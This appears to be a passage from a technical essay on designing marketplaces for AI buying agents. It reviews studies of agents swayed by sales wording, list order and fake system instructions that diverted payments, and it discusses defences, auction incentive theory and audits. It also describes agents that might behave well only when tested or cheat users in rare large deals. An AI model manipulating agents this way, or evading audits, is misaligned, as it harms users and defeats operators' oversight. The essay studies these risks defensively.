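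Praise sometimes led the models to choose a tool that could not do the job. When a tool's numeric limit was too low for the task, praise raised the rate at which nano chose it from 16 to 51 per cent, and the rate for mini from 0 to 21 per cent. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. Nano did worst with a 300 MB file, choosing a praised tool with a 5 MB limit over one with a 2 GB limit 80 per cent of the time. Mini made this mistake only in web search, where it sometimes chose a tool that returned 5 results for a task that needed 15.

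Wang fixed the main hypotheses in advance but added the split by type of limit afterwards, and calls the results provisional. Both models are also small, though owners may well use small models for routine searches because they are cheap. In a looser exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still favoured the listing with more sales language, but by less than the four other models tested.

### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

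*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, released by Microsoft in October 2025, where agents search, exchange messages, make proposals and pay. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are either restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two features such as parking. If the purchase meets every requirement, the customer's payoff is twice the items' average price, minus what it paid. Otherwise, the customer loses what it paid.

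When Bansal and colleagues gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit to customers. The agents did worse when they had to write their own search queries. Even then, the leading commercial models did better than a rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right items, regardless of its other features.

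Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

The agents also strongly favoured whoever replied first. They accepted the first proposal 60 to 100 per cent of the time and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, although it was 4.5-fold in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors.

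If the proposals are equally good, the customer loses nothing by taking the first, so these rates alone do not measure the harm. The losses from longer lists are better evidence of it. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early offers from them, but the extra text may also have worsened the models' choices. Either way, a provider in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from doing better work.

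The last set of tests covered manipulation, from invented credentials to fake system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and some attacks diverted all their payments to the manipulator. A persuasion-robust agent could still fall for invented credentials, because they are false statements of fact, but fake system instructions should not affect it at all, because they add no facts about the product.

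*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that a higher opening price from the seller generally led to a higher final price in haggling, and that prices were lower when the buyer opened. This does not necessarily violate persuasion robustness, because an opening price may reveal something about the seller's costs.

Training may make agents less swayed by first offers. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller's agent that pursued one of three buyers because that buyer's opening bid was slightly higher than the others, and missed a buyer with a much larger budget. It captured 1.5 per cent of the possible gain. After reinforcement learning, the agent tested all three buyers before choosing one and captured 84.7 per cent. These figures come from illustrative transcripts. A marketplace operator also cannot require outside makers to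 train their agents this way.

### Does the first place in a list matter?

The evidence on list order is less consistent than that on reply order. In Magentic Marketplace, the leading models chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, regardless of each business's position in the search results. But *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a benchmark in which shopping agents chose products from the top half of the page 77 per cent of the time.

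Longer lists have also produced conflicting results. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models favored options near the start of lists of up to 160, and a test with reversed numbering indicated that this was due to the options' order rather than their labels. However, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found little position bias in most models, and less than in people, when 48 songs were listed in random order.

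Some small models hardly compare the options. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) left several small models out of its main analysis, partly because these models kept choosing the first of two hotel rooms, whatever the rooms offered.

With identical listings, the two GPT-5.4 models in Wang's test chose the first about 86 per cent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the second 79 per cent of the time. Nano's position preference disappeared when one tool covered the wrong region. Order may therefore do users little harm when one option is clearly better, but it can still decide which of two equally good providers gets the business. The operator can also sell the first position. Buecheler and colleagues found that it was worth a price premium of at most 3.2 per cent with the most price-sensitive models, but 14 per cent with GPT-4o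 mini.

### Fixing the bid before reading the listing

The most reliable repair is to keep the seller's wording away from the bid. Sun and colleagues prove that an agent is persuasion-robust under three conditions:

- The user's value is fixed before the agent reads any message, and independently of it.
- The agent commits in advance to a fixed rule for turning that value into a bid.
- Anything else the rule uses comes from a verified record that is identical for all messages stating the same facts.

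In the earlier auction, two agents committed to bidding their users' values would bid 100 and 90 whatever the listing said. A few lines of code could do this without a language model. The conditions prevent persuasion even if the bidding rule is bad, but in a second-price auction the best rule is to bid the user's value.

A value fixed in advance cannot reflect useful information in the listing. If the user assumed that an archive was clean and the listing accurately describes the scans as poor, the agent still bids 60 for something worth 20. The verified record could include scan quality, and the user could set a separate value for each grade, but only if somebody thought to include that field beforehand. Somebody also has to turn listings into records, and if a language model does it, a seller can try to manipulate that model instead of the bidding agent.

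### Structured listings

An operator can replace free text with fields such as price, file-size limit and languages covered. Wang tested this with pairs of tools in which only one had a high enough numeric limit for the task, and any praise was for the other. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 nano chose the tool that could do the job.

| Format | With praise | Without praise |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 49% | 84% |
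| Structured fields | 75% | 88% |

Removing the sales text helped more than changing the format. For mini, changing the format alone made no clear difference, while removing the sales text from structured listings added 13 points. Structuring a listing can increase the bias if the sales text stays. When Buecheler and colleagues gave product details as structured data to Jev, a model that outputs choice probabilities instead of text, the premium for the best-seller sentence rose from 2.0 to 10.8 per cent.

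Hiding the sales text also hides merits that no field covers. A provider that offers a month of free corrections could not tell buyers until the operator added a field for it, which puts unusual services at a disadvantage. Sellers can also lie in the fields, so the operator still has to check the numbers.

Labels keep all the text but work less consistently. In Wang's exploratory tests, a "Sponsored" label reduced how often four of five models chose the promoted tool by 26 to 34 percentage points and barely affected the fifth. A warning in the agent's instructions clearly affected only Claude Sonnet 4.6. A label can also turn agents away from a sponsored tool when it is the better choice.

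### Keeping data apart from instructions

Another approach separates the user's instructions from the text that the agent reads while carrying them out. The agent may use a listing to fill in a price or a delivery date, but nothing in the listing can change its task or authorise a payment. This separation is meant to prevent attacks like the one in an experiment cited by Sun and colleagues, in which hidden instructions changed the rankings of a shopping agent built on AP2.

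Strictly separating instructions from data does much less against ordinary persuasion. A claim such as "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" is not an instruction, so it passes through as data and can still affect the agent's choice. Strict separation also blocks instructions the user would want followed, such as a provider's request to send the scans in a different format. To follow these, the agent would need a list of permitted requests or would have to ask its user.

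### Shuffling the order

Randomising the order of listings makes position bias fairer to sellers without removing it. If an agent chooses the first of two identical providers 86 per cent of the time, shuffling gives each provider half the business on average. But an agent that always takes the first offer still gives its user a random provider, so an even split of sales is not evidence that agents compared the offers.

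Shuffling a long list also removes the search engine's relevance ranking, and agents that contact only a few businesses depend on that ranking. An operator could use the ranking to choose a shortlist and shuffle only the shortlist.

The operator could remove the advantage of replying first by holding all proposals until a deadline and delivering them together. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) offers some support for this from newer models, including Claude Opus 5. When models searched step by step, putting a misleading document before a correct one raised the rate at which nine models adopted the wrong answer by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When all the documents arrived together, nine of ten models showed no detectable order effect. The comparison is imperfect because models that received everything at once also had more evidence from the start.

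Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it saw the misleading document first but also opened the correct one. When it did not open the correct one, it adopted the wrong answer 43 per cent of the time. So delivering proposals together would help most if agents then read all of them. The wholesaler would have to wait for the deadline. It would also no longer learn from a quick reply which providers were free to start, but the proposal form could ask for a start date.

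## Guarantees that allow for error, and how to measure them

Even in a well-designed auction, some agents will bid wrongly because a listing swayed them or they are still learning. Auction rules are also often not exactly truthful. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik note in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (2019) that most real auctions use first-price rules, partly because these are easier to explain and partly because a truthful auction of many items can require a bid on every possible bundle. An operator that cannot rule out lying can still ask how much an agent would gain by it and how much damage a few misbehaving agents could do.

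### How much a lie could earn

A mechanism is γ-incentive compatible if no participant can raise its expected utility by more than γ by misreporting, provided the others report truthfully. In the notation used earlier,

E[*u*(*t*, *r*; *t*)] ≥ E[*u*(*s*, *r*; *t*)] − γ for every *t* and every *s*.

With γ = 0, this is Bayesian incentive compatibility.

The average gain from lying can be small even when some gains are large. Suppose a bidder in the half-price auction, where the winner pays half its report, has a value of 60. Reports are whole numbers, and its only rival is equally likely to report 10 or 50. If the bidder reports honestly, it always wins, pays 30 and keeps 30. How much more it could earn by lying depends on what it knows about the rival's report.

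| What the bidder knows | Best misreport | Gain over honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Only the probabilities | 51 | 4.50 |
| The rival's report, whichever it is | 11 or 51 | 14.50 on average |
| That the rival has reported 10 | 11 | 24.50 |

The definition of γ uses the first row, for the type that gains most. Studies of auctions run by neural networks usually report an average like the second row. Truthfulness in dominant strategies would require even the third row to be zero. An agent that can learn rival bids before submitting its own may therefore gain much more than γ.

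A small γ means that an honest participant gives up little, but participants may still lie, and their lies may do harm. Suppose an operator asks providers whether they are better at printed or handwritten invoices, and providers earn 10.05 for a printed job and 10 for a handwritten one. A handwriting specialist gains only 0.05 by claiming to be better at print, but a wholesaler with handwritten invoices may then get a table worth 70 instead of 100.

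Few people would bother to lie for a gain of 0.05 per job, but an agent's maker has to program the lie only once, and the agent would earn an extra 5,000 from it over 100,000 jobs.

### Faulty and colluding agents

Some participants do not respond to incentives as expected. *Computer Science and Game Theory* (Halpern, 2008) gives the example of the file-sharing network Gnutella. Sharing files used up bandwidth and risked lawsuits, so no rational user should have done it. Almost 70 per cent of users shared nothing, but the top 1 per cent of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses.

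*Fault-tolerant Implementation* (Kfir Eliaz, 2002) assumes that the designer knows the maximum number of faulty participants, but not who they are or what they will do. Everyone else needs a strategy that remains best whatever the faulty participants do, and the mechanism must still produce the intended outcome. Dominant strategies satisfy only the first requirement. In a second-price auction, a bidder who values the item at 60 should still bid 60 when a faulty rival who values it at 40 bids 500, but the item goes to the wrong bidder.

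Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern (2006) allow for collusion as well. Halpern summarises their definitions:

- A set of strategies is *t*-immune if no group of up to *t* participants can lower anybody else's payoff, whatever the group does.
- It is *k*-resilient if no coalition of up to *k* participants can deviate in a way that benefits all its members, even if they communicate.
- It is (*k*, *t*)-robust if it is *t*-immune and remains *k*-resilient whatever any *t* participants do.

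*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) defines *t* as the number of players whose utilities are unknown. Uncertified agents fit that description well.

Suppose nine evaluators each check whether a file has the right hash, at negligible cost. The operator follows the majority and pays each evaluator 3 for voting with it. Two evaluators secretly own the provider and would share 60 if a bad file passed, and two more are faulty and may vote either way. The five honest evaluators always form a majority, so they still receive 3 each. The two owners cannot get a bad file approved even if both faulty evaluators vote with them, and they lose 3 each by trying. Honest voting is therefore (2, 2)-robust. With eight evaluators, the two owners and the two faulty evaluators could tie the vote.

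Few markets can fully meet this standard, because immunity is hard to achieve when participants compete. A second-price auction, for example, is not even 1-immune, because a bidder who values the item at 60 earns 15 against a rival bid of 45 but nothing if that rival malfunctions and bids 500.

The nine evaluators also rely on an operator to count their votes honestly. Abraham and colleagues studied when participants can replace a trusted operator by exchanging messages among themselves. The table applies the conditions Halpern lists to a case with two participants who collude and two who behave arbitrarily.

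| Condition | Fewest participants | What else the result requires |
|---|---|---|
| *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* | 13 | Nothing about the others' utilities |
| *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* | 11 | Known utilities and a way to punish deviation |
| *n* > 2*k* + 2*t* | 9 | A broadcast channel; participants may still gain slightly by deviating |
| *n* > *k* + *t* | 5 | Cryptography, a registry of public keys and limited computing power; participants may still gain slightly by deviating |

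The first condition suits strangers best, since nobody has to know what the others want. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (2021) states this theorem for synchronous games, where everyone acts in step. A marketplace would need deadlines to approximate that. It is also unsafe to assume that the faulty participants will act independently of the colluders. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) shows that the analysis can treat both groups as one adversary.

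All these conditions count participants, not accounts. If one owner can register five of the nine evaluators, it can approve any file it likes.

### A share of the value without equilibrium

Robust equilibria still require most participants to play their equilibrium strategies, and learning bidders may never settle into one. *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2012) proves that many auctions nevertheless achieve a fixed share of the greatest possible total value, as long as bidders have no regret.

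A first-price auction shows why. Suppose one bidder always has the highest value, 100, in a long series of auctions. If that bidder has no regret, it earns at least as much on average as it would have by always bidding 50. That bid would have earned it 50 whenever all its rivals bid below 50. In every other auction, some rival bids at least 50, so the seller receives at least 50. The bidder's average earnings and the seller's average revenue therefore add up to at least 50. The other bidders do not lose money on average, because they could have bid zero. Total value is the sum of all bidders' earnings and the seller's revenue, so it averages at least half of the possible 100.

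The general condition is called smoothness. A mechanism is (λ, μ)-smooth if bidders have comparison bids, like the 50 above, that would together have earned them at least

λ × (greatest possible total value) − μ × (revenue),

whatever bids they actually face. No-regret play then achieves at least λ/max(1, μ) of the greatest possible value. In the example, λ is 1/2 and μ is 1. A comparison bid drawn at random from a suitable distribution raises λ to 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent.

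The bound weakens gradually if bidders have some regret. When μ is at most 1, the bound falls by the sum of the bidders' average regrets. If two bidders in the example each have an average regret of 3, the guaranteed value falls from 50 to 44.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- The bidders and their values stay the same throughout, a point that *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (2015) stresses before extending the theory to values drawn afresh each round.
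- Bidders who use several mechanisms at once have fractionally subadditive values, which rules out goods that are worth more together than separately. The lab that needs both cluster hours violates this.
- In auctions that are only weakly smooth, such as the second-price auction, nobody bids above their value.

Without the ban on overbidding, an auction can perform very badly even when no bidder has any regret. Suppose one bidder values an item at 100 and always bids zero, while a second values it at 1 and always bids 150. The second bidder wins, pays nothing and earns 1. The first would have to pay 150 to win, so neither has any regret, yet the auction achieves only 1 per cent of the possible value. An agent whose training rewarded winning might well overbid in this way.

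The first condition is also harder to meet in open marketplaces, because providers come and go. Hoefer, Kesselheim and Kodric (2015), in *Smoothness for Simultaneous Composition of Mechanisms with Admission*, study bidders that can reach each mechanism only some of the time. With ten mechanisms, there are 1,024 combinations of open and closed ones. Hoefer and colleagues show that a bidder can use one learning algorithm for all these combinations, instead of learning separately for each, and still achieve a good share of the total value. Their main results require a more restrictive condition on values, called lattice-submodularity.

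None of these bounds protects the seller's revenue. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, two bidders that value an item equally keep their bids low together. The seller receives less than half the item's value, but total value is as high as possible whichever bidder wins.

### Estimating the largest gain from samples

If an operator has no proof that its rules are truthful, it can try to measure how far they fall short. Balcan and colleagues estimate γ in four steps:

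1. Draw *N* sets of rivals' types at random from the market's distribution.
2. For each true type and each possible false report, calculate the average gain from lying over the *N* sets.
3. Take the largest of these averages.
4. Add a margin for sampling error.

With *r*ₖ for the *k*th set of rivals' types, the third step computes

max (1/*N*) Σ [*u*(*s*, *r*ₖ; *t*) − *u*(*t*, *r*ₖ; *t*)],

where the maximum is over all true types *t* and reports *s*.

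There may be infinitely many possible reports, so a program can test only some of them. Balcan and colleagues show how this can go wrong in a first-price auction. A bidder values the item at 100 (scaled up from 1 in their example), and the program tries only bids of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. A truthful bid earns nothing, so the gain from lying is whatever the false bid earns.

| Rival bids in the sample | Largest gain the program finds | Largest possible gain |
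|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60 and 80 | 25 | Almost 30 |
| Four bids between 77.5 and 85 | 0 | Almost 15 |

In the second case, a bid just above 85 would win every auction, but the program tests 75, which always loses, and then 100, which leaves no profit, so it would wrongly report that the auction is truthful. Balcan and colleagues prove that an evenly spaced grid works if it is fine enough and the points where utility jumps are sufficiently spread out. They show that this holds for several common auctions under mild assumptions.

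The margin for sampling error can also be large. For *n* participants and a confidence of 1 − δ, their basic theorem sets it at

2√((2*d*/*N*) ln(*eN*/*d*)) + 2√((1/(2*N*)) ln(2*n*/δ)),

where *d* measures how complicated the utility functions are, and utilities lie between −1 and 1. Take ten participants, *d* = 2 and 95 per cent confidence. If utilities instead run from −100 to 100, the margin is about 16 with 10,000 samples and still just under 2 with a million. An operator that wants to guarantee a γ of 0.05 would need far more data than most marketplaces have.

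The estimate also assumes that participants' types are independent. If they are not, the rivals sampled for each type must be representative of those it faces. For example, a provider with expensive computing may mostly compete with others that pay the same high prices. No sample can establish truthfulness in dominant strategies, because that property must hold for every possible set of rival reports, including ones that never occur in the data.

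### Why nobody can compute the gain exactly

With ten items and 1,000 possible values for each, a single bidder has 10³⁰ possible reports. A computer checking a billion per second would take more than 30 trillion years to check them all.

A cleverer method is unlikely to remove this difficulty in general. Dube shows why by building a mechanism around a logical formula. The first participant's report affects the outcome, and every other participant's type is either true or false. If the first participant misreports, it gains 1 when the others' types make the formula true, and nothing otherwise. Deciding whether honesty is a dominant strategy therefore requires deciding whether any combination of the others' types makes the formula true. No known algorithm does this quickly for all formulas. Calculating the average gain is harder still, because it requires counting all the combinations that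 do so. With 50 other participants, there are about 10¹⁵ possible combinations.

This obstacle applies when a short description represents an enormous number of types, as with a language model that accepts any text as a report. If the operator can list every type and message in a table of manageable size, it can compute the gain directly.

The largest gain from lying can also be computed exactly, but each check covers only one set of values. Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) do this in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* by translating an auction run by a neural network into an integer program, a type of optimisation problem that software can solve exactly. They had to modify the network to make this possible.

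### Searches that miss the best lie

Nobody knows which auction earns a seller the most, even with only two items and two bidders, so researchers have trained neural networks to choose winners and prices. To check that bidders gain little by lying, the researchers run a search that starts from random false reports and improves each one in small steps. Any gain the search finds is real, but it can miss a larger one, so it gives a lower bound on the true gain when an operator needs an upper bound.

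*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) repeated these checks with a more careful search. The table gives average gains for three bidders and ten items, each worth between 0 and 1.

| Auction network | Original search | Gain with original search | Gain with new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1,000 starts, 2,000 steps | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| ALGnet | 300 starts, 300 steps | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
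| RegretFormer | 1 start, 1,000 steps | 0.0052 | 0.3658 |

RegretFormer's original search found about one seventieth of the gain. The network had also appeared to earn more revenue than the others, 6.18 compared with about 5.5. You et al. think it probably achieved this by giving up truthfulness. The revenue figure assumes honest bids, but the network gives bidders good reason to bid dishonestly.

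Running a search for longer uncovers larger gains from lying, but progress is slow. For ALGnet with five bidders, a three-hour search found a gain of 0.00015, and a 217-hour search found 0.0052. The new search found the same gain as the 217-hour search in about 1.2 hours, because it first finds the best lie about each item separately and starts from those lies.

These single-item lies also provide a quick test of other searches. A bidder can lie about one item and tell the truth about the rest, so the true maximum gain from lying must be at least as large as the best gain from a single-item lie. With ten items, finding that gain takes 10,000 trials, compared with 10³⁰ to try every combination of lies. ALGnet's original figure was below this minimum, so its search had missed a more profitable lie.

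Adding up the single-item gains often comes close to the true gain from lying, but the sum isn't an upper limit. If a bidder profits only by lying about two items together, every single-item gain is zero, and so is their sum. For the same reason, even the new search may have missed larger gains.

### Corrections that err on the safe side

Dube proposes recording such measurements in a certificate that identifies the mechanism and the exact version of every agent. The certificate also states the number of samples, the confidence level and the largest estimated gain users could earn by misleading their own agents. This gain equals the within-range regret described earlier.

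Dube makes a certificate conservative by correcting for the search and the sampling separately. At each sampled set of types, the operator should use a method that cannot underestimate the gain from lying, such as the exact check by Curry and colleagues. Dube also accepts a careful search like the one by You and colleagues, but this seems too lenient, because even a better search can miss the best lie.

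The operator then needs an upper limit for cases outside the sample. Balcan and colleagues' margin provides one, and some alternatives are tighter when the measured gains vary little. Conformal prediction also provides one and needs very few assumptions. If the operator measures the gain exactly at 99 sets of types drawn independently from the same distribution, the next set has at most a 1 per cent chance of producing a gain above the largest of the 99. This does not limit how large that gain could be.

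### Testing again after an update

A certificate describes particular versions of the agents, so it can become wrong when a maker updates a model. Dube calculates how much an update can increase the gain from lying. Suppose the update changes each agent's message by at most Δ, whatever its user reports, and a utility changes by at most *L* per unit of change in a message. With *n* agents, the utility from any report changes by at most *Ln*Δ. The gain from lying is the difference between two such utilities, so it can rise by at most 2*Ln*Δ.

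This lets an operator skip tests after small updates. It publishes its latest estimate plus a slack *s*, and tests again before the accumulated changes could use up that slack. If the total change over the whole period is *B*, the number of tests is at most

*K* = ⌈2*LnB*/*s*⌉ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With *L* = 1, ten agents, a total change of 0.5 and a slack of 0.1, this gives 2 × 10 × 0.5/0.1 + 1 = 101 tests. Each test covers a further change of 0.005, whether that comes from one update or a thousand.

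Each of the *K* tests has a chance δ of error, so confidence in the whole series is only 1 − *K*δ. If each of the 101 tests has a 1 per cent chance of error, this formula guarantees nothing. For 95 per cent confidence overall, each test's chance of error must be below about 0.05 per cent. This requires only moderately more samples, because the margin depends on the logarithm of δ.

The assumption about *L* is a bigger problem. In a first-price auction with a rival bid of 50, a bidder with a value of 100 earns almost 50 by bidding 50.01 and nothing by bidding 49.99. No reasonable value of *L* allows such a small change in the bid to change utility that much. The rule could still work on average if bids are spread out enough that such close auctions are rare, but Dube's proof assumes that utility changes gradually for every set of types.

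The operator also has to know how much the agents have changed. Providers can update a model without telling anyone, and most of the models in Dube's experiment ran under names that can point to a new version at any time. The operator could send each agent the same set of, say, 50 test reports every day and compare its bids, but an updated language model might bid as before on those reports and very differently on another.

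### What an operator can learn about strangers

The operator's most reliable measurements are of its own rules, because it can run them on any reports without involving an agent. To estimate γ this way, it needs a realistic sample of participants' types, but its records contain only their bids. If bidders with a value of 60 have been bidding 30, an operator that treats bids as values will test its rules on values that are too low. Records from a second-price auction are better, but only if agents bid truthfully in it.

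Measuring the agents is harder. Their makers may keep the models private, so the operator can't check them exactly and has to rely on searches that can underestimate the gain. An agent may also recognise a test, for instance because the request comes from a new account or no money changes hands. Dube's certificate assumes that each agent follows a fixed rule. If an agent behaves well only when it is tested, more samples make the operator more confident in a wrong result.

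One solution is to choose which bids to audit only after agents have submitted them. Volunteer users could give the operator a sealed record of what they had told their agents, and the operator would open a random selection and compare them with the bids. As long as agents could not tell which users had volunteered, they could not behave differently under test, because no bid would have been chosen for audit when they submitted it.

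If 300 random audits found no misconduct, the operator could be 95 per cent confident that misconduct affected fewer than about 1 per cent of volunteers' bids. But an agent that cheated its user in one deal in 10,000 would pass 300 audits about 97 per cent of the time, and it could cheat only in the most valuable deals. The operator should therefore audit large deals more often, and perhaps the largest ones every time.
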